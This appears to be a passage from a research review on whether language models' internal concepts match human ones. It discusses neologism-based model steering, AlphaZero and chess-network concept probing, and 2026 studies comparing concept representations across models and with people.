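Later research has used neologisms mainly to control models. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that neologisms steered models better than a common form of fine-tuning with the same data and settings. When asked what a neologism meant, the model sometimes made up more new words, which doesn't much help someone who wants a definition. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the new word on questions about the trait it stands for, to give the model a richer understanding than requests for "a ___ answer" can.

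### Are a model's concepts mostly human ones?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and models divide the world into concepts differently. They argue that calling a neuron a "sentiment neuron" encourages researchers to assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment, whereas a new word would remind them to check. They accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept at length, but consider such descriptions too clumsy for regular use. If people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, they couldn't form words such as "houseboat".

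Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that superhuman systems will widen the gap between models and people, because those systems will do things that nobody yet knows how to do. They are replying to the objection that models are becoming more like people as they improve, so the differences will disappear.

Pierucci and colleagues add a mathematical argument that a model could have concepts for which people have no words. Each property divides a network's possible internal states into those that have it and those that don't, so a network with N states has 2^N possible properties. Ten states allow 1,024 properties, and a real network has vastly more states, so people could never describe most of its possible properties concisely. But most of these properties are arbitrary groupings, and a network uses very few of them. The argument therefore doesn't show that any model has concepts without words. Pierucci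 and colleagues agree that this is an open empirical question, and they expect a large overlap with human concepts because models learn mostly from human text.

They also argue that researchers keep finding familiar concepts partly because they use methods designed to find them. That is a fair criticism of probes. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts, but researchers often judge their features by whether someone can describe them. Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for structures that recur reliably and affect behaviour, but whose descriptions are poor or keep changing. Such a feature could still be a blend of familiar concepts, which the theory of atomic features predicts for small dictionaries.

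AlphaZero also provides some of the best evidence for shared concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from its activations, although it was trained without human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. It detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones, and describes the deeper representations as alien. The deeper layers may instead have dropped information that was no longer needed to choose a move, much as the maze-solving model's activations contained less of the map after it had reasoned.

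Studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether different language models share concepts. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) finds that different models relate concepts to one another in similar ways, well beyond what word co-occurrence explains. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) finds strong agreement between Qwen models of different sizes but only weak agreement between model families. Neither result shows whether people use the same concepts, because models could share a distinction that people don't make.

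Direct comparisons with people show partial agreement. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared models with people's ratings of meaning and brain responses, and found a selective match. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models' individual judgements of sentences were fairly close to people's, but the overall pattern of similarities among those judgements matched less well. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) studied the kinds of association that give abstract concepts their meaning. The best of 21 models had an average correlation with people of about 0.33, compared with 0.91 between people, and larger models weren't reliably closer.

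These differences are real, but the researchers could describe them in ordinary language. They suggest that a model may use a familiar word for a somewhat different concept, but they are little evidence that it has concepts people can't express. No study has yet shown that a language model relies on a concept of that kind.

Because language models learn from human text, a goal or value inside one is more likely to be a variation on a human concept than something wholly foreign. That could change as training relies less on human text, since AlphaZero developed unusual ideas without learning from any human games. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests testing interpretability methods on superhuman chess models and biology models. Researchers could then use the result of a game or an experiment to check a concept that nobody can name.
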